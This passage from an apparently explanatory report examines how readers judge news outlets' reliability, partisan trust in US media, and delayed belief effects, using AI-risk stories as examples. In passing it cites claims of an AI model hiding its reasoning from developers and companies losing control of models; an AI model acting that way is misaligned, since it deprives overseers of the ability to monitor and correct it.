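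If the readers who started at 0.20 and 0.60 then see another story from the same outlet, on a subject where both start at 0.20, the first will reach 0.35 and the second 0.46. They disagree about this subject only because they disagreed about the previous one. As *Knowledge through social networks* points out, people often have little else to judge a source by. Someone who has never dealt with a source directly can either assume some general level of reliability or infer it from how believable the source's claims are. An outlet that wants to keep its readers' trust therefore has a reason to withhold a true claim that they will not believe.

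Independent reports from other outlets can restore trust in the first outlet, but copies of its report cannot. If a second outlet of the same kind independently reports the claim that started at 0.20, belief in the claim rises from 0.47 to 0.75 and trust in the first outlet recovers from 0.48 to 0.64. A third independent report raises that trust to 0.73, which is higher than it was at the beginning.

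An improbable claim does not always make its source less credible, though. In *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, McGrew (2025) considers a witness who tells the truth three times out of four and announces the winner of a fair lottery with 100 tickets. The announcement raises the probability that the named ticket won from 0.01 to 0.75, so the witness is as credible as before. Every ticket was equally unlikely to win, and a false report could have named any of the 99 losing tickets, so it was unlikely to name this one. If a second, equally truthful witness names a different ticket, each witness's chance of being right falls to about 0.43.

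An outlet likewise loses no trust by reporting that a model scored exactly 73% on a test, although any particular score was unlikely beforehand. It does lose trust if its readers were confident that no model could score above 20%. The lottery also helps to explain what Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which people can have more confidence in an unlikely story from several independent witnesses than in a likelier one. Two people who invent stories separately will rarely invent the same odd detail.

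### Reports against an outlet's slant

Reliability as defined here has no direction, but real outlets often lean one way, and a reader who knows the lean can use it. For example, an outlet that is alarmed about AI might report a danger with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.6 if it were not, a ratio of 1.5. An outlet that usually mocks such alarm might report it with probability 0.3 if it were real and 0.05 if it were not, a ratio of 6. The same story would raise a reader's belief that the danger is real from 0.20 to 0.27 if it ran in the first outlet, and to 0.60 if it ran in the second. The mocking outlet misses most real dangers, but its rare warnings are much stronger evidence because its slant would not lead it to publish them.

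Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, applied this idea to political advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, extended it to foreign policy, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

Calvert also concluded that a rational person should sometimes choose sources that share their own leaning. Suppose a reader will write to their representative about AI only if they put the probability of danger above 0.5. If they start at 0.20, a warning from the alarmed outlet raises their belief only to 0.27, which is too low to make them act, but a warning from the mocking outlet could raise it enough. For a worried reader who starts at 0.70, the alarmed outlet is more useful. If it is silent about a danger it would normally report, the reader's belief should fall to 0.37, whereas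 silence from the mocking outlet would leave it at 0.63. Each reader does best with the outlet that shares their view, even if they don't enjoy being agreed with. This works only if the outlet would break with its usual line when the facts demanded it, because an outlet that never did would be useless to any reader.

Readers can also misjudge an outlet's slant. An outlet that mocks fears about AI in general may be hostile to one company, which would give it a reason to publish a damaging story about that company's model.

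### Where people depart from the model

The theorem describes how a reader should combine beliefs. Several experiments have compared it with what people do, but none used claims about AI.

Hahn and colleagues tested whether people combine the source with the strength of the evidence. They asked 97 sixth-form students in South Wales how convincing they found arguments on topics such as the safety of a new drug. Each argument cited either one experiment or fifty, and the person making it had read about the evidence in either *Science* or a circular email. Both factors mattered, and *Science* had a larger advantage over the email when the argument cited fifty experiments, as the theorem predicted.

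In a second experiment, with 120 undergraduates, the message praised an energy drink and came from either a consumer watchdog or a spam email. A middling argument, made up mostly of endorsements, was more persuasive from the watchdog. But a strong argument, which cited laboratory tests and percentages, changed beliefs by a similar amount whichever source it came from. Hahn and colleagues consider this compatible with the model, and with only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Readers may also have been wrong to treat the two sources alike, because a spam email can invent test results as easily as endorsements. Readers may likewise put too much trust in a doubtful site that fills its AI stories with precise figures.

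People judge sources by their claims. Collins and colleagues described a speaker, such as a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, who recommended either an ordinary cough remedy (plenty to drink) or an odd one (valium). In the first experiment, an unexpected claim lowered ratings of the speaker's reliability by about 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and an expected claim raised them by about half a point. The rise appeared again in a second sample, but the fall was much smaller and could have been due to chance. In a further experiment with 416 people, a speaker who had first said something odd was 0.64 points less convincing on an unrelated subject than one who had said something ordinary.

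In these experiments, belief in a claim fell by 0.7 points in one sample and 1.7 in the other when participants learned that an unreliable person had made it. An outlet that reports at random, like the unreliable type in the worked example, can never lower belief in this way. Collins and colleagues prefer a model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, in which a source can be "anti-reliable", meaning that its claims are evidence for the opposite. A simpler explanation is that participants, who first rated the claim with no speaker attached, may have imagined an ordinary, fairly trustworthy one, so some of the drop could be the loss of that initial trust.

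Cook and Lewandowsky (2016), in *Rational Irrationality*, studied the third reader's response, in which a report moves someone the wrong way. They told representative samples of Australians and Americans that climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are causing global warming. Acceptance rose among Australians, most of all among supporters of free markets, but fell among Americans who strongly supported free markets. A Bayesian model could reproduce the fall if these people actively distrusted climate scientists, for instance because they saw the agreement as groupthink or conspiracy. The model shows that the response can be coherent, but not that anyone reasoned this way. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) did not find the fall again in a larger American sample. Readers who distrust an outlet probably ignore its warnings far more often than they take them as proof of the opposite.

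Young and de‐Wit (2025) ran the best test of slant in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*. Their model treats a biased source as one that says whatever suits its side. They showed 145 British participants dialogues in which a usual supporter of the government or the opposition called a new policy beneficial or harmful, then asked what the listener should believe. Sources were more persuasive when they spoke against their own side, and the model explained 95% of the differences between the average answers.

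In their second study, 724 people read two headlines from an invented newspaper, *The Enquirer*. The first claimed that a tax policy had boosted or damaged the economy, and participants were told that neutral experts had found evidence for or against this. The second made a claim about a crime policy. The second headline was about 11 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale when it took the opposite line on the government from the first than when both took the same line. The model had predicted a difference of 3 points. The experts' evidence on the first headline had no significant effect on how persuasive the second was. Participants may have paid too much attention to the newspaper's political consistency and too little to its accuracy. The studies asked what a fictional character should think about a fictional country, so they cannot show how people treat outlets and parties they care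 about.

People also tend to revise their beliefs less than the theorem requires. In the classic experiments, participants who watched someone draw red and blue poker chips from a bag were too cautious in judging which mix of colours it contained. Hahn and colleagues suggest that they may have had good reason, since experimenters often fixed the draws in advance and participants may have suspected it.

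Distrust can explain almost any failure to update, which makes the explanation hard to test. Noor and Yang (2026) found a way in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. Suppose a report has a 0.6 probability of appearing if a claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. If readers completely trust what they know about the outlet, only the ratio of these probabilities matters, so a report with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.01 should have the same effect. If they do not, a report that was very unlikely in either case will make them suspect that the stated probabilities are wrong. For example, suppose a reader starts with a belief of 0.20 and sees a 0.70 chance that the stated probabilities are right and a 0.30 chance that the report is uninformative, appearing with probability 0.4 whether or not the claim is true. The common report then raises the reader's belief to 0.42, and the rare one only to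 0.24. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Saeed in which making a signal rarer changed people's conclusions, although the ratio stayed the same. They also cite one by Hu in which 95% of participants behaved as though they were not completely confident in their information. So some of what looks like stubbornness may be doubt about the source, and to separate the two, researchers have to ask people how far they trust it.

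## Partisan trust in news outlets

In US polls, trust in the news differs sharply by party. Trust polarization, the gap between political groups in which outlets they trust, could divide beliefs about AI in two ways. Republicans and Democrats may hear different claims because they follow different outlets, and they may respond differently to the same claim. Almost all the evidence is American, and the experiments were mostly about topics other than AI, such as war, vaccines and COVID-19.

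### How far each party trusts the news

Americans' trust in the mass media recovered slightly in Gallup's yearly poll in September 2026. Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, attributes most of the rise to Republicans. Fischer's *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (2026) reports that their trust rose from 8% to 22% in a year, while Democrats' trust slipped from 51% to 50%. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026), based on a survey of 5,193 adults the same month, found increases in both parties. The Reuters Institute's *United States* (2026) instead recorded a five-point fall, to the lowest level since the institute began tracking American trust in 2015. Newsroom America's *Trust in US news falls to all-time low* (2026) gives the institute's figures for the political left and right.

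| Survey in 2026 | What counts as trust | All adults | Democrats (or left) | Republicans (or right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | A great deal or a fair amount, in mass media | 33% | 50% | 22% |
| Pew | A lot or some, in national news organizations | 62% | 73% | 50% |
| Pew | A lot or some, in local news organizations | 75% | 81% | 69% |
| Pew | A lot or some, in social media sites | 38% | 40% | 37% |
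| Reuters Institute | Trusting news most of the time | 25% | 32% | 15% |

The levels differ mainly because the survey questions use different thresholds, and "some" trust is a low one. The Reuters Institute had published its figures by June, so trust may also have dropped early in the year and recovered by September. In all the surveys, Democrats trust the news more than Republicans do. Pew's gap between the parties on national news was 13 points in 2016, 43 points in June 2021 and 23 points in 2026. It is much narrower than it was five years ago but still wider than before Donald Trump's first presidency.

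The parties look further apart when asked about journalists' motives. In an October 2026 poll from the Medill Local News Initiative's *Alliance for Trust/Medill Trust Tracker* (2026), 77% of Republicans said most journalists try to manipulate the news for political or commercial purposes, against 24% of Democrats. Yet half of Republicans told Pew they had at least some trust in national news. If both polls are right, at least a quarter of Republicans hold both views. They seem to think of the news as slanted but still useful, so low trust ratings don't show that people ignore what they read.

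### Trust in particular outlets

People asked about the news media in general can answer with whichever outlet annoys them most in mind. In *The Political Gap in Americans' News Sources*, Shearer, Eddy and colleagues (2025) asked 9,482 adults in March 2025 about 30 named sources. They asked which sources people had heard of, then which of those they trusted, and then which of the remaining ones they distrusted.

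Democrats and Republicans have nearly opposite views of CNN and Fox News. Among Democrats, 58% trusted CNN and 14% distrusted it, while among Republicans 21% trusted it and 58% distrusted it. Fox News was trusted by 56% of Republicans and distrusted by 64% of Democrats. Democrats were more likely to trust than distrust most of the 30 sources, while Republicans were more likely to distrust than trust most of them. According to the Associated Press' *Study finds little agreement between Republicans and Democrats* (2025), *Forbes* and *The Wall Street Journal* were the only two sources that both parties were more likely to trust than distrust.

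Most Republicans had either not heard of the Tucker Carlson Network or had no view of it. Only 14% trusted it, fewer than trusted CNN, and just 6% distrusted it. Only three in ten adults had heard of Axios (29% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats), so its name probably meant nothing to most Americans when it published its story about employees who feared their own companies' models. The experiments with invented outlets suggest that an unfamiliar name has much the same effect as no name. Regular readers of Axios were, on average, particularly liberal and Democratic. More people may know Axios now, but it is still the kind of outlet whose AI reporting reaches most of the public under another outlet's name.

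*Local news outperforms network brands' trust levels* (NewscastStudio, 2026) lists the Reuters Institute's trust scores for news brands. Of people familiar with each source, 56% trusted local television news and 53% trusted local newspapers. No national brand reached 50%. BBC News scored 47%, *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* 43% each, CNN 40% and Fox News 33%. Fox News also had the highest distrust of any brand in the survey, at 48%.

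An outlet's political reputation can shift within a year. Trust in CBS News fell from 48% to 38% after its parent company merged with a firm headed by the son of a Trump ally, and the new owners appointed Bari Weiss, a critic of "woke" politics, as editor-in-chief. Trust in Fox News fell by as much. These figures cover the whole public, so trust in an outlet could have risen in one party while falling in the other. An experiment that used the CBS logo in 2020 to represent a mainstream source might give a different result today.

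### Who hears the claim at all

The outlet carrying a claim affects who encounters it, before trust comes into play. *How Media Diets Changed in the US* (Jayko, 2026) reports a survey of 1,500 adults in the two weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. Fox News and CNN each had a regular audience of 35% of adults. Among Republicans, 59% regularly got news from Fox News and 26% from CNN. Among Democrats, 52% regularly got news from CNN and 21% from Fox News.

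Audience differences this large are enough to produce a partisan gap in belief even if Democrats and Republicans respond identically. Suppose a warning about AI raises belief from 20% to 40% in everyone who hears it. If only CNN carries the warning and all its regular users see it, average belief rises to about 30% among Democrats and 25% among Republicans. If only Fox News carries it, average belief rises to about 24% among Democrats and 32% among Republicans. A pollster who found either gap might attribute it to prejudice or partisan reasoning, even though it came only from differences in who heard the warning.

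Republicans also depend more on a single outlet. In the 2025 survey by Shearer and colleagues, 57% of them regularly got news from Fox News, and no other source reached more than 27%. Democrats relied on several outlets, including CNN (48%), NBC (47%) and ABC (46%). For many Republicans, seeing an AI story therefore depends heavily on whether Fox News covers it, while a Democrat who misses the story on one network has a good chance of seeing it on another.

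Partisan audiences overlap. About a quarter of Republicans watch or read CNN, and Jayko found that its use had risen in both parties since 2025. Self-reported news habits are also hard to interpret. Shearer and colleagues found that 22% of Republicans regularly got news from *The Joe Rogan Experience*, a podcast. A year and a half later, Jayko found that about 2% of all adults used it as a regular source, though the same series of surveys showed it losing only four points in the previous year. The two surveys nearly agree on Fox News and CNN, so the difference may come from what people count as news.

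Americans on the left are also more likely to use news websites. According to Newsroom America, 65% of them do so each week, against 38% of those on the right, so an exclusive published on a website first reaches a larger share of the left than of the right. Social media, which 56% of Americans use for news every week, could reduce this imbalance because the parties trust it about equally little, and Republicans under 30 trust it nearly as much as Democrats of the same age. But the posts people see there come from accounts they follow or similar ones, so the imbalance may persist.

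### Two hosts on one channel

The clearest evidence that choice of source can change behaviour comes from a comparison within a single outlet. In early 2020 Sean Hannity and Tucker Carlson had the two most-watched cable news shows in the United States, both on Fox News. *Misinformation During a Pandemic* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2020) uses the difference in what they told viewers about the coronavirus. Carlson warned about it from early February, while Hannity at first dismissed the risk and began to change his position only in late February. Independent readers coded transcripts of the shows to check this account.

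The researchers then surveyed Fox News viewers about when they had changed their behaviour because of the virus. Those who preferred Hannity changed theirs five days later than other Fox viewers and eight days later than Carlson's viewers, according to IPS News. Counties where more people watched Hannity relative to Carlson had more cases from early March and more deaths from mid-March, after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences and the size of the Fox News audience.

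People choose which host to watch, so cautious viewers may have preferred Carlson. To deal with this, the researchers used the time of sunset. People watch more television after dark, and Carlson's show started an hour before Hannity's, so sunset time affected how many people in a county saw each show, for reasons unrelated to their attitude to disease. The estimates from this method pointed in the same direction.

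Both groups of viewers watched the same outlet and mostly shared a party, but they heard different messages from different hosts. Carlson's viewers acted on his warnings, which goes against the idea that conservative audiences are closed to alarm. A label such as "Fox News" is also a poor guide to which position on a new danger its audience will hear. AI is a new enough subject that hosts on one channel could easily disagree about it in the same way.

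The comparison with AI is imperfect. Viewers who believed Carlson could stay at home or wash their hands, and within weeks they could see hospitals filling up. A warning that a company cannot control an unreleased model gives viewers nothing comparable to do. The study also measured the effect of weeks of repeated viewing by loyal audiences, which should be larger than the effect of an outlet's name on a single headline. The published version, *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2023), adds an experiment in which people across the political spectrum chose opinion shows over straight news, even when the researchers offered them large rewards for learning objective facts. If people make the same choice for news about AI, many will hear about it from commentators who can amplify or dismiss a report.

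### The messenger's party

Young and de‐Wit found that sources are more persuasive when they speak against their own side, but their study used fictional politicians. Matthew Baum and Tim Groeling's *Shot by the Messenger* (2009) tested the same idea on national security and the Iraq War, using an experiment and a national survey. Criticism of a Republican president moved opinion more when it came from Republicans, and praise moved opinion more when it came from Democrats. A message could also be more credible on a network that people saw as hostile to it than on a friendly one, just as the mocking outlet's rare warnings counted for more in the earlier example.

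Readers can use this rule only when they know which side a message helps. They knew this about news on Iraq in the 2000s, but it is much less obvious whether a report that an American company has lost control of an AI model helps Republicans or Democrats. Until the parties have recognisable positions on such claims, few warnings about AI will surprise readers because of who gave them.

*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) reports a survey experiment in which American adults read information about a new vaccine, misinformation about it, or the misinformation followed by a correction attributed to either Democratic or Republican leaders. The misinformation made people in both parties think the vaccine was more harmful, to a similar degree. The correction reduced this belief only when it came from leaders of the reader's own party, and the effect was about the same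 for Democrats and Republicans.

The alarming message persuaded readers in both parties, while the correction persuaded readers in only one. One explanation is that readers had no reason to connect the first message with any party, whereas the correction carried a party's name. The messengers were also politicians, who are more plainly partisan than newspapers, and vaccines were already a partisan subject even though this one was new. A news outlet that people only suspect of partisan bias would probably have a smaller effect. If beliefs about AI followed the same pattern, a frightening false story could persuade both parties while its correction persuaded only one.

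Experiments that vary the outlet's name find much weaker partisan effects, such as the rise of 0.15 standard deviations that Traberg and colleagues traced to outlets on the reader's own side. The slant of the headline itself matters more. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* pooled 31 samples in which researchers had sorted headlines by whether they suited Republicans or Democrats, and compared how people judged headlines that suited their own side with how they judged the others. Its scepticism score is positive when people make larger errors by doubting true news than by believing false news. The score was −0.20 for headlines that suited people's own side, which was not clearly different from zero, and 0.58 for the others, a difference of 0.78 standard deviations.

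The difference of 0.78 is large partly because the score adds the extra doubt about true headlines to the extra doubt about false ones. Ratings were about 0.39 lower for each type, which is still more than twice the effect of the outlet's name in the experiment by Traberg and colleagues. When headlines went against their politics, people believed both true and false ones less, but they were no worse at telling them apart.

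The pattern does not prove that partisanship corrupts people's judgment. Someone who thinks a policy is harmful has reason to be surprised by a headline saying it succeeded, and would doubt it even without wanting to protect their party. Pfänder and Altay leave open whether readers are politically motivated at all.

The mismatch account would explain why outlet names have so little effect here, since the wording of a typical Breitbart headline already shows which side it suits. AI claims often give no such hint. "A model hid its reasoning from its developers" suits neither party, so the name of a distrusted outlet gives readers a partisan cue that the text lacks. By this reasoning, partisan trust in outlets could affect belief in AI claims more than it affected belief in the political headlines in the experiments, at least while AI claims remain politically neutral. The experiments did not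 test this prediction, because they used headlines chosen for their slant.

### Whether AI claims already have a side

Alexandra Guisinger and Elizabeth Saunders (2017), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, studied how messages from politicians and experts change opinion on international issues. Most messengers could move opinion, whichever side they came from, when supporters of the two parties held similar views. The messenger's politics mattered much more where the parties were already divided. If the same holds for AI, the influence of a messenger's politics depends on whether the public has already divided by party.

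In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, when AI policy was largely bipartisan. They surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states and followed several AI laws through debate in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted replied, which limits what the survey can show about the rest, although the respondents were fairly representative of state legislators overall.

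They argue that the parties agreed early on because there was nothing to disagree about. No party owned the issue, few lobbies had formed, and legislators deferred to academics whom both sides respected. Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can end such a period: rival definitions of the problem, the policy tools proposed, who takes part in the debate, and the existing policy field to which the issue becomes attached. They call choosing a field where the parties fight less "subsystem shopping." Other researchers, for example, had found bipartisan support among local officials for using AI to plan for natural disasters, but a partisan divide among states over AI and consumer protection.

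The agreement then began to weaken as AI became linked to issues on which the parties already had positions, lobbying grew more organised, and legislators moved from mild measures to restrictive ones. Some outlets' coverage had also begun to diverge. Jacobson and colleagues cite research by Shaikh and Moran on coverage of facial recognition, which found that left-leaning outlets were more likely to stress the risks, while right-leaning outlets were more likely to promote the security benefits and warn about abuse by authoritarian governments abroad.

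The coverage of the Axios story shows how quickly a neutral claim can become partisan. Employees' fear of their own models does not belong to any traditional policy field. But Raw Story surrounded it with reactions from Democrats, and Casar wanted federal oversight of companies, which Republicans often oppose on other subjects. A Republican who first read the claim there could reasonably have taken it for part of a Democratic campaign. The same report might have looked quite different if a Republican senator had responded first or if the proposed remedy had been military.

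Polls show changes in opinion by party, but not all of these changes concern AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares the share of people with little or no confidence in two institutions.

| Little or no confidence in | Party | 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
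| | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

The first pair of figures reversed after a Republican replaced a Democrat in the White House. Most people were probably answering a question about the president, and the answers could reverse again after the next election. The change in confidence in companies is more informative. The parties were one point apart in 2024 and 12 points apart two years later, although the companies' leaders had also become closer to the new administration by then. But majorities of both parties lacked confidence on all four counts, so a warning that AI companies cannot be relied on to manage their own models has a receptive audience in both parties, and a larger one among Democrats.

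### The comparison with climate change

Climate change is the usual example of a scientific warning that became partisan, and its early years looked rather like those of AI. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised during his 1988 campaign to act on the greenhouse effect, and in 1992 he signed the United Nations climate treaty, which the Senate approved that year. Over the next two decades, the parties' supporters moved far apart on whether the problem was serious, or even real.

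There is a good case that AI risk will become a partisan issue, as climate change did. Jacobson and colleagues describe states moving from vague concern to binding rules, and scattered interests turning into organised lobbying. Climate policy went through a similar sequence once governments proposed to limit emissions. When a remedy would cost one party's allies a lot, they are tempted to doubt the danger. If AI turned partisan today, mainstream outlets would also be less able to keep the two parties agreed on the facts, because far fewer Republicans trust them. In 1997, when governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on emissions, 52% of Republicans told Gallup that they trusted the mass media, compared with 22% now.

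The argument against expecting AI to divide the parties as climate change has rests mainly on how many subjects AI touches. Limiting carbon emissions mainly hurts one industry, fossil fuels, and calls for one broad kind of remedy. AI affects jobs, schools, policing, war, fraud and children's safety, and each of these divides the parties differently or not at all. The parties often don't split even where a split might seem predictable. Jacobson and colleagues cite a study in which Democrats, who trust the police less than Republicans do, were more willing to support police use of AI for tasks such as predicting crime. The confidence figures also changed with control of the government, which suggests that neither party's supporters had yet settled on a position on regulating AI.

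People can also use AI and see its effects themselves, so some of their evidence does not come through an outlet. Few people in 1997 could tell from daily life whether the planet was warming. But someone whose employer has replaced half an office with AI agents, or whose mother has sent money to a scammer imitating a relative's voice, can see that something has changed without hearing it from CNN or Fox News. These experiences tell people little about whether an unreleased model is controllable, though, so partisan messengers still have the most influence over belief in the most extreme risks.

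AI seems more likely to split into several issues, some partisan and some not, than to produce a single partisan divide over its dangers. Warnings about biased policing software and warnings about Chinese surveillance already appeal to different audiences. The partisan response to warnings about loss of control is still unsettled, and the first prominent politicians to deny or champion these warnings may influence belief more than the outlets that carry them. The vaccine experiment suggests that once party leaders have taken sides, people will accept a correction only from their own side.

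## What readers believe after they forget the outlet

Most of the experiments on outlet names measured people's beliefs within minutes of reading. Weeks later, someone may remember reading that staff at AI companies fear their own models but not whether the story was on Axios or TMZ. Psychologists have studied what happens to belief in such cases since the 1940s, mainly by looking for the sleeper effect, in which a message that people first discounted becomes more persuasive over time.

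### From an army film to the sleeper effect

During the Second World War, the US Army showed its soldiers a series of propaganda films called *Why We Fight*. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield measured soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks after a film and compared them with the opinions of soldiers who had not watched it. The gap between viewers and non-viewers was wider after nine weeks, which was odd because persuasion normally fades. They published four possible explanations in 1949, and the one that caught on was that people forget where they heard something sooner than what they heard. A soldier who first dismissed the film as propaganda might later remember its content but not his reason for doubting it.

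Hovland and Weiss tested this idea in a 1951 experiment on four topics, including cinemas and atomic submarines. They attributed each message to a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source and asked for opinions straight afterwards and again later. The trustworthy sources had more influence at first but lost some of it, while the untrustworthy ones held steady or gained slightly. Kumkale and Albarracín calculated the size of these gains in their 2004 meta-analysis, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*. Agreement with the untrustworthy source rose on all four topics, by between 0.13 and 0.32 standard deviations, but the experiment had so few participants that each rise could be due to chance.

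### Three patterns that look alike

The gap in belief between readers of a trusted outlet and readers of a distrusted one can close in several ways. The invented figures below show the share of people who believe a warning right after reading it and six weeks later.

| Pattern | Read it in a distrusted outlet | Read it in a trusted outlet | Never saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute sleeper effect | 30%, then 40% | 50%, then 42% | 30%, then 30% |
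| Relative sleeper effect | 35%, then 35% | 50%, then 42% | 30%, then 30% |
| Fading boomerang | 20%, then 30% | 50%, then 42% | 30%, then 30% |

In an absolute sleeper effect, belief rises among people who saw the message with a discounting cue (a sign that they should not trust it, such as a disreputable outlet), and it rises more than it does among people who never saw the message. In a relative sleeper effect, belief merely falls less among people who saw the message in a distrusted outlet than among those who saw it in a trusted one. In a fading boomerang, the distrusted outlet first lowers people's belief in the claim, and their belief then returns to where it started.

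The gap between the two outlets shrinks in every row, so a study that compared only those outlets could not show which pattern had occurred. For AI warnings, an absolute effect would mean that a sensational outlet eventually convinces people, while a relative effect would mean that a careful outlet's advantage wears off.

Even a source that people distrust usually persuades them a little. Kumkale and Albarracín found no sign of a boomerang effect in the studies they pooled. Immediately after the message, people who had received a discounting cue agreed with it 0.19 standard deviations more than people who had seen no message.

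### Why doubt might fade first

The simplest explanation is that readers remember the arguments but forget who made them. Hovland and Weiss abandoned this idea when they found that most of their participants could still name the source. They proposed instead that people stop associating the message with its source. A reader could still say, if asked, that the story was on TMZ, but no longer thinks of TMZ when AI comes up in conversation.

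*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) proposed a third explanation, differential decay. It treated the message and the cue as two opposing messages whose effects both fade. If the two effects roughly cancel out at first and the cue's effect fades faster, opinion moves towards the message for a while.

The explanations make different predictions about the order in which people see the source and the message. If the link between the two simply weakens with time, it should do so whichever people see first. Pratkanis and colleagues ran 17 experiments, and in 16 of them students read short messages about products or policies on a screen and gave their opinions at various points in the session. Only five of the 26 tests in these experiments produced a significant sleeper effect, and in four of those five the discounting cue came after the message.

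The last experiment copied one by Charles Gruder and colleagues that had produced a sleeper effect in 1978. Students read a 1,000-word article against the four-day working week and underlined the main point of each paragraph. In a note, the editor told them that a new study had shown the article's conclusion to be false. Students who read the note after the article initially held opinions close to those of students who had read nothing on the subject. When the researchers telephoned them six weeks later, their agreement with the article had risen by 0.30 standard deviations. Agreement fell slightly among students who had read the note first.

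This supports differential decay over dissociation, but it does not rule out forgetting, since only 8.4% of the students could recall by telephone what the note had said. Kumkale and Albarracín point out that researchers can't easily tell whether a memory is gone or just hard to reach. The strong result also came from a single topic. Gruder and colleagues found no sleeper effect with a second message, about turning at red lights.

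Pratkanis and colleagues concluded that the sleeper effect is reliable when readers note the important arguments, learn the reason to doubt them only afterwards, and then rate how much they trust the source. People reading the news seldom do all three.

### How large the effect is

Kumkale and Albarracín pooled 72 data sets from 24 reports, mostly on American students. The table gives the average change in agreement between the first measurement and the later one.

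| What people saw | Change over time, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Message with a sign that they could trust it, such as a credible source | −0.21 |
| Message alone | −0.11 |
| No message | +0.08 |
| Message with any discounting cue | +0.08 |
| Message with a disreputable source as the cue | +0.02 |
| Message with a note disowning it as the cue | +0.22 |
| Discounting cue after the message, with readers able and motivated to think about it | +0.25 |

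The average gain for discounted messages (0.08) was no larger than the drift among people who had seen no message, so the average result is a relative sleeper effect. Under the best conditions the gain was 0.25, which would move a typical participant from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. An editor's note is a stronger cue than an outlet's name because it contradicts the claim directly. The closest figure for a disreputable outlet is 0.02, from 45 sets of data. When the disreputable source came after the message, the gain was 0.09, which was not clearly different from zero.

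On these numbers, most of the change is in messages from credible sources, which lost about twice as much influence over time as messages with no source. An outlet's good reputation makes its AI reporting more persuasive at first, but some of that advantage is gone a few weeks later.

A real gain requires a message that is convincing on its own and a cue strong enough to cancel its effect at first. The groups that resisted the message most at first moved towards it most afterwards. Kumkale and Albarracín concede that this may be partly statistical, since a group that scores low by chance the first time tends to score higher the second. The length of the delay made no clear difference, perhaps because people forget the arguments as well as the source.

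For a sleeper effect to occur, readers also have to think about the arguments. David Mazursky and Yaacov Schul showed people an advertisement for a new car, followed by a disclaimer. Those told to imagine driving the car and write down their thoughts about the arguments agreed with the advertisement more as time passed (by 0.59 standard deviations). Those without these instructions agreed less, though that drop could be due to chance. A worried reader who studies a detailed AI warning, and only then learns that the publisher is unreliable, would therefore be more likely to show a sleeper effect than someone who skims the headline.

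### Weak stories from trusted outlets

All these studies paired good arguments with a bad source. Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017) tested weak arguments from a credible source in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*. They reasoned that weak arguments can also make people discount a message, and that readers may forget the arguments and remember the source. For example, they write, many Americans remember that Michael Dukakis, the 1988 Democratic presidential candidate, was governor of Massachusetts, but very few remember what he said about prison reform.

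In the first of three experiments, 215 students judged the campaign material of an invented party in their student government. Some saw strong arguments, such as a promise of money for students with good grades, from candidates who lacked credibility. Others saw weak arguments, such as a plan to spend leftover fees on banquets for the student government, from credible candidates. The students gave their opinion, then answered questions that directed their attention to either the arguments or the candidates. They gave their opinion again about 45 minutes later.

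Support grew over time for weak arguments from credible candidates if students had concentrated on the candidates, and for strong arguments from less credible candidates if they had concentrated on the arguments. The other two experiments, one with a different topic and a two-week delay, had the same result. People's recall of the source and the arguments explained the change.

For news about AI, this suggests that a story with little evidence in a respected newspaper could become more persuasive over time if readers pay more attention to the newspaper than to the evidence. If a prestigious paper had run a version of the Axios story with as little evidence as TMZ's, a careful reader might have noticed the gaps at the time but remembered a month later only that a serious newspaper had reported it. This effect requires attention to the source but not a late cue, so it may apply to ordinary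 news reading better than the classic sleeper effect.

### Sensational headlines weeks later

An outlet can also signal that it is unreliable through the way it writes. *The Immediate and Delayed Beliefs in Headlines With High-arousal Sentence Starters* (2025), by Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues, is about openers such as "Shocking!" and "Warning!". According to Petrova (2025), in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*, the researchers ran five experiments with Chinese participants, using true claims about health.

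In the first experiment, 503 people rated how much they believed headlines about topics related to COVID-19. One group saw "Shocking! Smoking may bring lower back pain", for example, and another saw the same headline without "Shocking!" Such openers lowered belief. When the participants rated the headlines again 54 days later, all without openers, belief had risen among those who had first seen the headlines with them. The same pattern appeared in the second experiment, with general health news after two weeks, and in the third, with people who had also read a short article. In the last experiment, the openers also lowered belief in related claims that the headline had not made, and that belief later recovered too. Across the five experiments, both the initial fall and the recovery were of medium size.

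People saw "Shocking!" before a headline at the first rating but not at the second, so they could have believed it more simply because the reason for doubt was no longer on the screen. In the fourth experiment, the researchers reminded some participants of the original headline, including the opener, before the second rating, and belief recovered in this group as well. That conflicts with a 1953 experiment by Herbert Kelman and Hovland, in which reminding people of an untrustworthy source removed the small gain in agreement, though that experiment had so few participants that neither change was clearly different from zero.

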